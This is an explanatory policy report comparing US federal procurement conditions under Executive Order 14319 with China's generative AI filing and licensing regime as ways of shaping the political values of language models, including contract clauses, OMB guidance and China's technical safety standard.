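# Government purchasing conditions and market-wide licensing as ways to shape the values of AI models

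## How do purchasing conditions differ from licensing?

A government can try to influence what AI models say as a customer, through purchasing conditions, or as a lawmaker, through market-wide licensing. Purchasing conditions are requirements that a supplier must meet to sell to the government, and they apply only to companies that sell to it. Under market-wide licensing, a company may offer a product to the public only after official approval, registration or filing.

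The United States adopted a purchasing condition in July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. China has used licensing since August 2023. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require anyone who offers generative AI to the mainland public to uphold the core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of twelve. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and complete a filing, or *bei'an*, with the authorities.

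Both systems are in use. On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy reminded buyers that compliance with the order is mandatory, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. In China, providers had completed the filing for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a periodic notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on models already filed.

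### Where a model's values come from

A model's "values" are a pattern in its answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) define a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it. For immigration, they ask a model 50 questions, collect five answers to each, classify every answer and take the average. Developers shape that pattern at several points, some much easier for an outsider to reach than others.

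Training begins with huge collections of text, from which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three openly documented model families and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset, by ratios from about 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated closely with the models' stances (0.88 on average), in most cases before any further training. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation does not prove that different data would have produced a different model.

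Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference training). Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two sets of examples. One set, drawn from real conversations with an earlier chatbot, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. The other left the share of neutral answers almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. Preference training afterwards changed the model's stances little, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets usually take the same side. It did shift the model's values when the researchers built pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides.

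*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared how pre-trained and chat versions of seven open models judged which side had acted more justifiably in invented disputes between two countries, such as one over a shot-down aircraft. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no clear lean for or against China. Afterwards it favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to 1. The three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, but only Qwen ended up strongly favourable. Seven small models are too few to settle the general pattern, and the experiment cannot show whether anyone at Alibaba intended the result.

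These findings are in tension with those of Ceron and colleagues, who see the lean already in place after pre-training. The disagreement is probably due partly to subject matter, since a view on childcare subsidies differs from a preference between countries. It is also partly due to measurement, because pre-trained models answer questions erratically, and Bladon and Bent concede that their test may miss an existing preference. But Ceron and colleagues also found the sharpest political skew in the fine-tuning examples. Post-training therefore looks like the practical place to change a model's values on purpose.

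Some developers use a written text to shape their models' values. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a document it calls a constitution, describing the character it wants Claude to have. Claude uses the document to generate training conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic trains later versions on the results. Anthropic warns that the models do not always behave as the document describes.

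Two further layers, the system prompt and output filters, can be added to the trained model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and it can strongly affect the model's answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites work by Bućan and colleagues in which a persona in the system prompt, rather than the choice of model, determined the answers to political questions. Output filters block or replace certain answers before the user sees them.

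### What an outsider can reach

The system prompt is the easiest layer for an authority to control because it is plain text that an official can read or dictate. Lists of blocked keywords and the written rules for the people who label or rank answers are nearly as accessible. Training data is harder to inspect. Ceron and colleagues had to work from samples even though the datasets were open to them. A purchasing officer would learn almost nothing from examining the weights.

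The US and Chinese governments can ask for much of the same information. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out the order, lists what they may request in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies may ask about training, system prompts, filters and the vendor's own bias tests, but should avoid demanding weights where practicable. Chinese inspectors may require a provider to explain the sources and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. A US agency that buys through a reseller may get much less than it is allowed to ask for, since the reseller knows only what the developer chooses to pass on.

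An outsider can also test the finished model by questioning it. OpenAI's own test puts about 500 prompts to a model in five politically slanted wordings each and grades the answers for bias. Such testing matters because control over the accessible layers does not guarantee the result. When Bladon and Bent added a system message telling Qwen to answer neutrally, its lean towards China shrank by only 56% on one form of the question and 36% on the reverse form. A government that dictates the system prompt but never tests the answers could therefore wrongly believe it had bought a neutral model.

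### One company, two governments

A purchasing condition differs from a licence in whom it binds, what happens if a company refuses, when compliance is checked, and who judges it. Suppose a company called Quillmoor has a chatbot with subscribers in many countries and has trained it to take one side of a contested political issue.

The US order binds agencies, so Quillmoor takes on a duty only if it signs a federal contract. The Interim Measures bind Quillmoor as soon as it offers its chatbot to the public in mainland China, through an app or a programming interface, even if it never sells anything to the state. They also apply to services offered from abroad, and the internet regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

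Suppose a federal agency reads Quillmoor's documents, decides that the model breaks the neutrality principle, and asks for a change. If Quillmoor declines, the agency buys from someone else, and Quillmoor's subscribers notice nothing. If a contract is already running, the agency must allow a reasonable time for a fix before it can terminate the contract and charge Quillmoor for removing the system. That could hurt Quillmoor, especially if federal work is a large part of its income, but it can still sell to everyone else.

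In China, Quillmoor cannot lawfully open the chatbot to the public without an accepted filing, so a refusal shuts it out of the entire public market. If it launches anyway, the authorities can order corrections and then suspend the service. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a Chinese legal commentary on AI filings, describes a national enforcement campaign that began in April 2026 and made missing filings a priority. In the first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products for several kinds of violations.

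Purchasing conditions and licensing also differ in when officials check a model. The US check comes with the purchase, so Quillmoor's subscribers may have used the chatbot for a year before any federal official looks at it. The check continues for as long as the contract runs. Pentagon contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the government, went further. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes a contract clause that lets the government run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend use at any time. Chinese officials check a model before the public can use it and continue to supervise it afterward. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*,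 a 2024 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise, cites lawyers who had guided companies through the process. They said that companies hand over test accounts before launch and may have to retrain the model several times until the regulator is satisfied.

In the United States, each purchasing agency judges whether a model meets the conditions, so Quillmoor could fail at one department and pass at another. The agency relies largely on documents the vendor supplies, and Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves. In China, the Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices judge the models. Euronews (2024), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Chinese officials from these bodies were testing models with questions on political topics and on President Xi Jinping.

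Scholars disagree about whether China's filing requirement amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now simply register with a local office. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Bit Wise's own interviews support Sheehan's account, at least for public chatbots in 2024. If officials can withhold registration, it works as a licence for a company waiting to launch.

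### Nearly opposite scopes

The Chinese rules do not cover everything the US order covers. The order applies to what agencies buy, not to products offered to the public. Its opening section states that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work when companies sell them to private customers, and it bases the new conditions on the government's obligations as a buyer. OMB's memo keeps the same limit. It does not cover how agencies regulate AI use outside government, or the AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork.

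The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public. They exempt companies, research institutions and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. According to the Mondaq commentary, this in principle exempts a question-answering tool that only a company's own employees can access, although data protection law still applies to it. An earlier draft would have required a security assessment for every service offered to the public. The final text narrowed that duty to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). In practice, this phrase covers ordinary public chatbots.

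A Quillmoor assistant that summarises files for the staff of a US federal department must satisfy the order, while the same assistant on the internal network of a Shanghai manufacturer needs no filing. Quillmoor's consumer app would need a filing in China but would not have to satisfy the US order. The order affects the public directly only when an agency buys a chatbot and puts it on a public website, and OMB notes that agencies may want extra documentation for such cases. Otherwise, it can change what ordinary Americans read only through spillover, when a company changes the model it sells to everyone because one customer asked for a change.

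### Buyer power and sovereign power

Purchasing conditions rely on buyer power, which is what a government may do as a customer. A hospital chain uses the same power when it buys only software that behaves in a certain way. A seller can refuse such conditions and keep trading with other customers. Licensing relies on sovereign power, which is what a government may do as a lawmaker, backed by suspension orders and penalties. It applies to every seller in the market, including those that decline the government's business.

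The distinction between purchasing conditions and licensing can blur. A hospital chain cannot pass laws and buys software to run its hospitals, but a government might set a purchasing condition mainly to change products it will never use. The larger the customer, the more its refusal to buy feels like a command. Purchasing conditions still differ formally from licensing because they apply only to sellers who agree to them.

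Purchasing conditions and licensing can each promote almost any values, so the choice between them does not determine whether those values are good. The Interim Measures demand loyalty to the socialist system but also require providers to prevent discrimination by race, sex, age and health. A later US president could keep the order's procedures and reverse its idea of bias. Objections to the values are also separate from objections to enforcement, since a person can approve of truth-seeking and still doubt that a contracting officer can test for it. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports both kinds of objection to the US clause. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, called the neutrality requirement technically and contractually unworkable, which is an objection to enforcement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" can mean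 different things to different people, and better testing would not settle whose meaning should count.

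## What must a company promise to sell a language model to the US government?

What a company must promise depends on which agency is buying. Executive Order 14319 sets the two Unbiased AI Principles, OMB's memo (M-26-04) turns them into requests for documents, and each agency then writes its own contract language. By the autumn of 2026, the Pentagon's contract templates contained both principles, while the General Services Administration (GSA) had removed most of the neutrality wording from its clause.

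### The executive order

The order's opening section cites three incidents as reasons for acting, without naming the companies. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order attributes such failures to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). The Federal Register text defines DEI broadly, to include both distorting facts about race or sex and the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

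Two of the three incidents involve images, but the binding sections cover only large language models, which the order defines by their ability to answer in natural language. For image and voice tools, OMB tells agencies to follow its guidance on documents "where practicable".

Under section 3, agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the two principles. The truth-seeking principle applies when a user wants factual information or analysis, so it does not cover a request for a poem. The model must then answer truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

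The neutrality principle requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

That exception is wide, so for developers the principle is largely a rule against hidden slant. Suppose a federal employee asks the model made by Quillmoor, the invented company from the previous section, for a speech in favour of higher import tariffs. The model may write it, because the user prompted the judgment. If Quillmoor has instructed its model to favour free trade and shows that instruction to every user, the judgment is arguably "readily accessible", so Quillmoor has not broken the rule either. Section 4 supports this reading, because it requires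 OMB to let vendors comply by being open about ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results.

It is unclear how much protection disclosure gives. Documents that Quillmoor gives to a contracting officer may not be accessible to the employee who types the question. The exception also applies only to the rule for developers, so a model that "manipulates" its responses might still fail to comply even if its maker discloses everything.

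The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further. A lean that a model picks up from its training data, like those Ceron and colleagues measured, is hard to call intentional, unless perhaps the developer knew about it and chose to leave it.

Under section 4, every new contract for a language model must contain the principles and make the vendor liable for the cost of removing a noncompliant system. The order neither defines nor caps these "decommissioning costs", which could plausibly include moving data out of the system and rebuilding the software connected to it.

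Only agencies can enforce these requirements. Like executive orders generally, this one creates no right that anyone else can enforce against the government in court, so a rival vendor or a citizen cannot use it to force an agency to drop a slanted model.

### OMB's memo

OMB published M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memo covers any language model an agency buys, including one inside a larger software product, however the agency plans to deploy or modify it. It exempts national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military operations, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also exempts models that agencies obtain free under an open-source licence, but agencies should check those against the principles before using them.

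OMB's memo repeats the order's neutrality principle almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". The omission makes the memo sound more even-handed than the order, but the memo cannot amend the order.

Every solicitation must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model
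- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

These requirements are easy for large developers to meet, since they generally produce the policy, the card and the tutorials anyway. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that OMB sets no minimum level of detail, so vendors can answer in generalities. Hickok's example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias", and OMB's minimum list does not clearly rule out such a card.

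An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it. The enhanced list covers the system prompts, filters and bias tests mentioned earlier, as well as any controls that a reseller has added to someone else's model. OMB recognises that the two principles will not matter equally in every use. It expects truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for example.

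Two items on the enhanced list concern outside influence. Agencies may ask which training or development took place abroad, and in which country. They may also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". A company that had altered its model to pass China's filing would have to disclose that if an agency asked. As worded, the item also covers US states, so a change made to satisfy a state's AI law would count. OMB does not disqualify a model for such changes.

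The memo relies on materiality for enforcement. A requirement is material if it is important enough to the contract that the government may refuse to pay or end the contract when the vendor breaks it. OMB advises agencies to label the relevant disclosure requirements as material to eligibility and payment, to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Because the label applies to disclosure, a vendor that withholds its system prompt after an agency requests it is more clearly in breach than one whose model gives a slanted answer.

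Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a process for staff to report bad outputs. OMB calls for agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, so if the memo expires, agencies would still have to put the principles into contracts, but with less guidance.

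### Three agencies, three promises

In May 2026, the Department of Energy turned the OMB memo into a contract clause that requires more than the order does. The contractor promises that its system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. A systematic slant breaks this promise even if it is unintended or disclosed, unless the user explicitly asked for a particular perspective. The contractor must also run bias tests, including "prompt-pair" tests, which typically ask the same question from opposing political sides, and must pay to fix any material bias the government finds.

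The Energy Department's clause makes both the disclosures and compliance with the principles material. But it omits decommissioning costs, which the order told agencies to charge to vendors. It also doesn't apply to the contracts under which private companies run the department's laboratories, because officials had not yet worked out how to apply the principles to research.

GSA's clause affects more sellers, because other agencies order through the contracts GSA negotiates. It went through three versions in seven months. GSA published the first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and the second, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), in June as a request for comments. It issued the final clause on 28 September.

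| | March draft | June draft | Autumn clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance | must "ensure" compliance | "reasonable efforts" at factual, objective answers |
| Neutrality wording | bars "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | bars ideological dogmas in general | mostly gone |
| Suspension | until the contractor fixes the problem | until the contractor fixes the problem | at any time |
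| Decommissioning costs | no cap | capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | capped at 25% of the affected order |

The March draft was stricter than the order in one respect. It barred contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, without the order's exception for those that users prompt or can readily see. On a literal reading, publishing its instructions would not have helped Quillmoor comply. The draft also prohibited a system from refusing a request under the vendor's own "discretionary policies". That would have let the government override a company's acceptable use rules, although GSA specified that vendors would not have to retrain their models.

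GSA dropped the ban on refusals in June but tightened the neutrality duty. The revised draft removed the words "commercial efforts", and Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that a contractor could then no longer excuse a biased model by citing its supplier's commercial practices. The draft also listed places where bias might enter, including training data, fine-tuning and system prompts, so a reseller would have had to guarantee work done by another company.

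The June draft added some procedural protection for contractors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the March draft gave contractors no period to fix a problem and did not require the government to explain its decision. Under the June draft, a contractor would owe decommissioning costs only if it received a specific written notice and failed to fix the problem. The government would also have to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding.

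The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, still asked GSA to limit the duty to commercially reasonable efforts. Digital rights groups wanted the principles removed. GSA largely met both requests in the final clause, and a spokesperson told Will that the revisions reflected stakeholder feedback.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from the standard purchasing regulations before formal rulemaking. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies only when the government is buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It generally does not cover a contractor that uses a chatbot for its own back-office work. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA plans to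 add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, the large set of standing contracts from which agencies order. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor covered by the clause may have to meet it even when another company controls the model.

Vendors no longer have to promise neutrality, but the clause still lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend it if it fails. This is better for a vendor that fears a lawsuit or a bill, since "reasonable efforts" is a forgiving standard. But the change may make planning harder, because the government can choose what it tests for. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the order, which requires contracts to demand compliance with both principles. An agency that orders through GSA could add its own neutrality term.

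The Pentagon set such terms in its guidance of 20 October, which arrived seven months after OMB's deadline for updating policies. MeriTalk reports that the guidance sets no department-wide deadline of its own. It keeps both principles and supplies three templates, which Harper describes. One is a form on which the office that needs the model selects the documents to demand, and the other two are standard language for solicitations and for the contract itself. Individual commands and agencies may adapt all of this to the risk of each purchase, but Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors.

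### From a slanted answer to termination

Suppose the Army uses Quillmoor's assistant for ordinary office work, under a contract that contains the Pentagon's template language. An employee asks for the main arguments for and against raising the federal minimum wage. The assistant gives five arguments in favour and one against, then recommends the increase.

The employee can report the answer to Quillmoor through its feedback channel, or to the Army through the process that OMB requires agencies to have. Hickok worries that complaints will mostly reach the vendor, which has an interest in downplaying them. The agency's own process partly addresses that worry for federal employees, but it doesn't help a member of the public who gets a slanted answer from a chatbot on a government website.

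If officials see an apparent violation, they send Quillmoor a written notice, and Quillmoor has 15 business days to respond. If they send the notice on Monday 2 November 2026, the response is due by Tuesday 24 November, allowing for the Veterans Day holiday. The deadline is only for the response, and a repair may take much longer.

Quillmoor could dispute the finding. Because language models answer with some randomness, the company might ask the same question 100 times and show that the recommendation appeared only three times. It might show that the employee had prompted the judgment by earlier asking for help arguing for the increase. It could also argue that nobody at the company intended the slant, although that defence would be weaker if its own tests had already revealed a pattern.

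Quillmoor could instead accept the finding and fix the model. Changing the system prompt for the Army's version is quick and cheap, but may not be enough, as Bladon and Bent found with Qwen. Retraining would change the model itself, but would cost more. The Army could check either fix by asking the model for the arguments for and against *cutting* the minimum wage, then comparing the two answers for length, tone and strength of argument.

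If the repair works, the contract continues. If Quillmoor refuses to make one, the Army can rely on the materiality terms to terminate for default. The order requires a reasonable period to cure the fault before Quillmoor has to pay for decommissioning, but neither the order nor OMB's memo specifies its length, so two Army offices could set different periods for the same fault.

The other clauses would give the government different remedies for the same answer. The Energy Department could demand a corrective action plan and, if Quillmoor failed to carry it out, withhold payment for the affected work. It could also record the failure in Quillmoor's past-performance evaluation, which might hurt the company's later bids. Under GSA's clause, the government could suspend the assistant that afternoon. If it later terminated for cause, Quillmoor would owe decommissioning charges of at most 25% of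 the affected order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

That cap may be tiny in practice. According to Hickok, xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency, and OpenAI signed a contract for $1. A quarter of a 42-cent order is about ten cents. For companies that sell at such prices to get their products into government offices, losing that access would be the main penalty.

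### Enforcement and the Grok complaint

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model are "pretty harsh". An early test of that claim came when a coalition including Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned OMB that buying or deploying Grok violated the order. The coalition cited answers containing claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and doubts about the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

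Hickok wrote that by 25 March 2026 the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use. The chatbot was available on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform with more than 3 million users. Hickok calls the treatment of existing contracts "a massive loophole". xAI's 18-month contract, for example, predates OMB's memo by about three months, so it could continue until about March 2027 without the new terms unless an agency chose to amend it.

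The inaction is therefore weaker evidence of biased enforcement than it first appears. In March 2026, agencies' deadline for updating their policies had passed only two weeks earlier, and the contract may have contained no neutrality promise for xAI to break. Still, an administration that took the principles seriously could have amended the contract or stopped using the model. Outsiders would also struggle to detect milder enforcement, since an agency can send a notice and accept a correction without announcing either.

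### What can "neutral" mean?

The administration's order predicts that Americans of all ages will learn and get information through AI, and argues that ideological agendas built into a model make its answers less accurate. It concludes that the government has an obligation not to buy such models. A benefits office already expects its clerks to keep party politics out of their answers, and it can reasonably expect the same of its software. The order also does not require perfect balance. It targets agendas that developers encode intentionally, allows disclosure, and instructs OMB to take technical limitations into account.

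One objection is that DEI is the only dogma the order names, and all three incidents point in the same political direction. The definition of DEI makes this worse because it covers both the distortion of facts and the mere "incorporation" of certain concepts, such as unconscious bias, which is a subject of psychological research. A truthful model asked about hiring might need to summarise that research, including the disputes over it, and a hostile official could treat the summary as ideological. Truth-seeking and neutrality would then require different answers.

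Defenders of the order can reply that "such as" introduces an example, and that the rule for developers covers partisan judgments of every kind. Later drafting supports this reading, since OMB left the reference out in December 2025 and GSA removed it in June. One of the incidents also implies a rule that is hard to call partisan, that a model which celebrates the achievements of one race on request should do the same for another. Most people would accept that rule whichever race the model had refused. The text can therefore support even-handed enforcement, but whether agencies enforce it that way depends on how they treat complaints such as the one about Grok.

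A deeper objection is that no model can be fully neutral. Hickok argues that bias is inherent in the data and design of every AI system, because a model amplifies the views most common in its data. Word choice can also favour one side, as when a model asked about a tax on inheritances must choose between "estate tax" and "death tax". Giving both sides equal space favours whichever has the weaker evidence. Refusing to answer is not neutral either, because the developer must make a political judgment about which questions are too controversial.

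Contract language cannot remove this problem, and can make it worse. Read literally, the Energy Department's promise not to disfavour "any" viewpoint would protect the view that the Moon landings were faked, but the truth-seeking half of the same clause would require the model to reject that view. A sensible official would put truth-seeking first on questions of fact and apply neutrality only to questions of value. But many political disputes mix the two. In the minimum wage debate, economists disagree about the empirical question of whether a higher minimum reduces employment, and people must also judge whether higher pay would justify losing some jobs.

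A buyer can ask for approximate neutrality even if full neutrality is impossible. Prompt-pair tests measure whether a model treats mirrored requests alike, and disclosure lets users allow for the remaining slant. OMB's enhanced list already includes both, and some companies run such tests on their own models. These measures answer much of the objection that neutrality is impossible. Readers can tell a fairly balanced newspaper from a party pamphlet even though no newspaper is perfectly neutral, and an agency can make the same distinction between models.

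It does not settle who chooses the questions or how much slant is too much. *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, an article by lawyers on JD Supra, responded to the March draft by asking how GSA would define "ideological dogmas". The groups that wanted the principles removed pressed the same point in August. One of them, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that the June draft's undefined terms and government-run tests would give officials wide discretion, which an administration could use to pressure developers into adapting their models to its own political aims (EPIC, 2026).

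GSA's final clause only partly addressed this objection. It removed the undefined duty but kept the tests, which may cover bias, truthfulness, safety, ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government". Publishing the test questions would let outsiders check them for political slant, but it would also let vendors train their models to pass, as Hickok says they already do with popular industry benchmarks. An agency could let outsiders check its standard for slant without giving vendors the actual test questions by publishing only its scoring rules and some sample questions.

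## What must a company do before offering a model to the public in China?

Before a company opens a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it must test the model against a detailed technical standard and then give officials access to test it themselves. The central government's Interim Measures impose this duty, but most of the details come from later standards and from the practices of the officials who handle filings.

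### What the Interim Measures forbid

Article 4 requires everyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the core socialist values, which include prosperity, democracy, freedom, patriotism and honesty. It then bars content that Chinese law already prohibits, and gives examples:

- incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system
- content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image
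- separatism, and content that undermines national unity and social stability
- terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred and ethnic discrimination
- violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information"

Article 4 bans content that promotes subversion or harms the nation's image, and it does not qualify these bans. Its rules on discrimination and accuracy are less strict. They require a provider to take "effective measures" to prevent discrimination and make answers more accurate, so a company that made a serious effort has a defence when its model gives a discriminatory or inaccurate answer.

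The draft of April 2023 required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate". The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, called this a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. Language models sometimes produce false statements, so every provider would have been in breach from the first day. The final text requires providers only to make efforts to improve accuracy.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the *producer* of the content. A chatbot's answers count as the company's own publications, even when a user has worked to elicit them, whereas a social network mostly carries what its users write. If the provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating the content, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the content to the authorities, so a keyword filter alone would not be enough.

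Under Article 17, services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also complete the security assessment and the filing. The Interim Measures do not define what counts as either. The exemption for non-public services may also be narrower than its wording suggests. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials read "public" broadly and may count some products meant only for business customers as public.

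### Two filings

Companies usually complete two separate filings. The older one is the algorithm filing. It began with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, and rules on synthetic media extended it in January 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI regulation. The company registers on a national website, then submits a self-assessment and a public description of how its algorithm works. The 2022 rules give companies ten working days *after* launch to file, and lawyers told Bit Wise that the filing is largely a formality.

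The second filing is much harder. Lawyers call it the large-model filing, and the Cyberspace Administration developed it in practice before any regulation described it. Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, gives the sequence:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration and obtains the form.
2. It assesses its own model, writes the documents and creates test accounts.
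3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
4. The provincial office sends the application to the national regulator, which reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review.
5. The national regulator issues a filing number, or the company has to start the filing over.

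The documents a company must submit include a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for people who label training data, the list of blocked keywords and the company's test questions. The company must also supply two kinds of test account, one with its moderation layer on and one with it off. Officials can therefore see whether a model avoids forbidden content by itself or depends on a filter to catch it. The US guidance, by contrast, lets agencies ask about a vendor's filters but does not call for access to the model without them.

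It is less clear who tests the models. Some of Bit Wise's interviewees said that provincial offices do, others said that these offices only forward the paperwork, and several said that the regulator hires outside agencies. The regulator does not publish what it asks, but every insider interviewed for Bit Wise expected political and other content controls to be the main concern.

In February 2026, Beijing officials said that filing there took two months on average, after the city introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants. Companies in the city had by then filed 216 models, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Filing can cost tens of thousands of yuan. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a major laboratory would barely notice this expense, but a student start-up would. A start-up may recover some of the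 money, because many local governments now offer support such as subsidies only to companies that have completed the filing.

Applications that directly call a model someone else has already filed go through a lighter procedure called registration. A travel agency that uses a filed model to add a chat assistant to its website registers with the local office and does not have to submit a safety assessment report. It receives a launch number instead of a filing number. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, applications already online should display the name and number of the model they use. The travel agency's assistant inherits most of its behaviour from the underlying model, so registration lets officials influence many products through a few models.

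### The technical standard

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets the pass marks, which the Interim Measures do not contain. It published a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. The successor to that document, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated both, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Some of the companies that take the test, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped to draft the 2025 standard, along with universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

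Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of the core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice.

The eight violations of core socialist values closely follow the list of banned content in Article 4. In practice, a model "upholds" these values by avoiding certain content. The standard does not measure whether the model supports equality, honesty or any of the other ten values.

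A company first samples each source of training data, and it may not use a source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters the remaining data and checks the result. If it uses foreign data, it must combine that data "reasonably" with domestic data, but neither version defines "reasonably".

To run the checks, the company builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and three banks of questions, which it updates monthly. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, drawn from the political and discrimination risks. The third has at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs.

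| Check | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | at least 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | at least 98% free of listed risks |
| Answers to the main bank, by hand | 1,000 questions | at least 90% free of listed risks |
| Answers to the main bank, by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% free of listed risks |
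| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

The third bank prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses to answer any question that mentions China. The model has to discuss the political system, and officials can then judge what it says.

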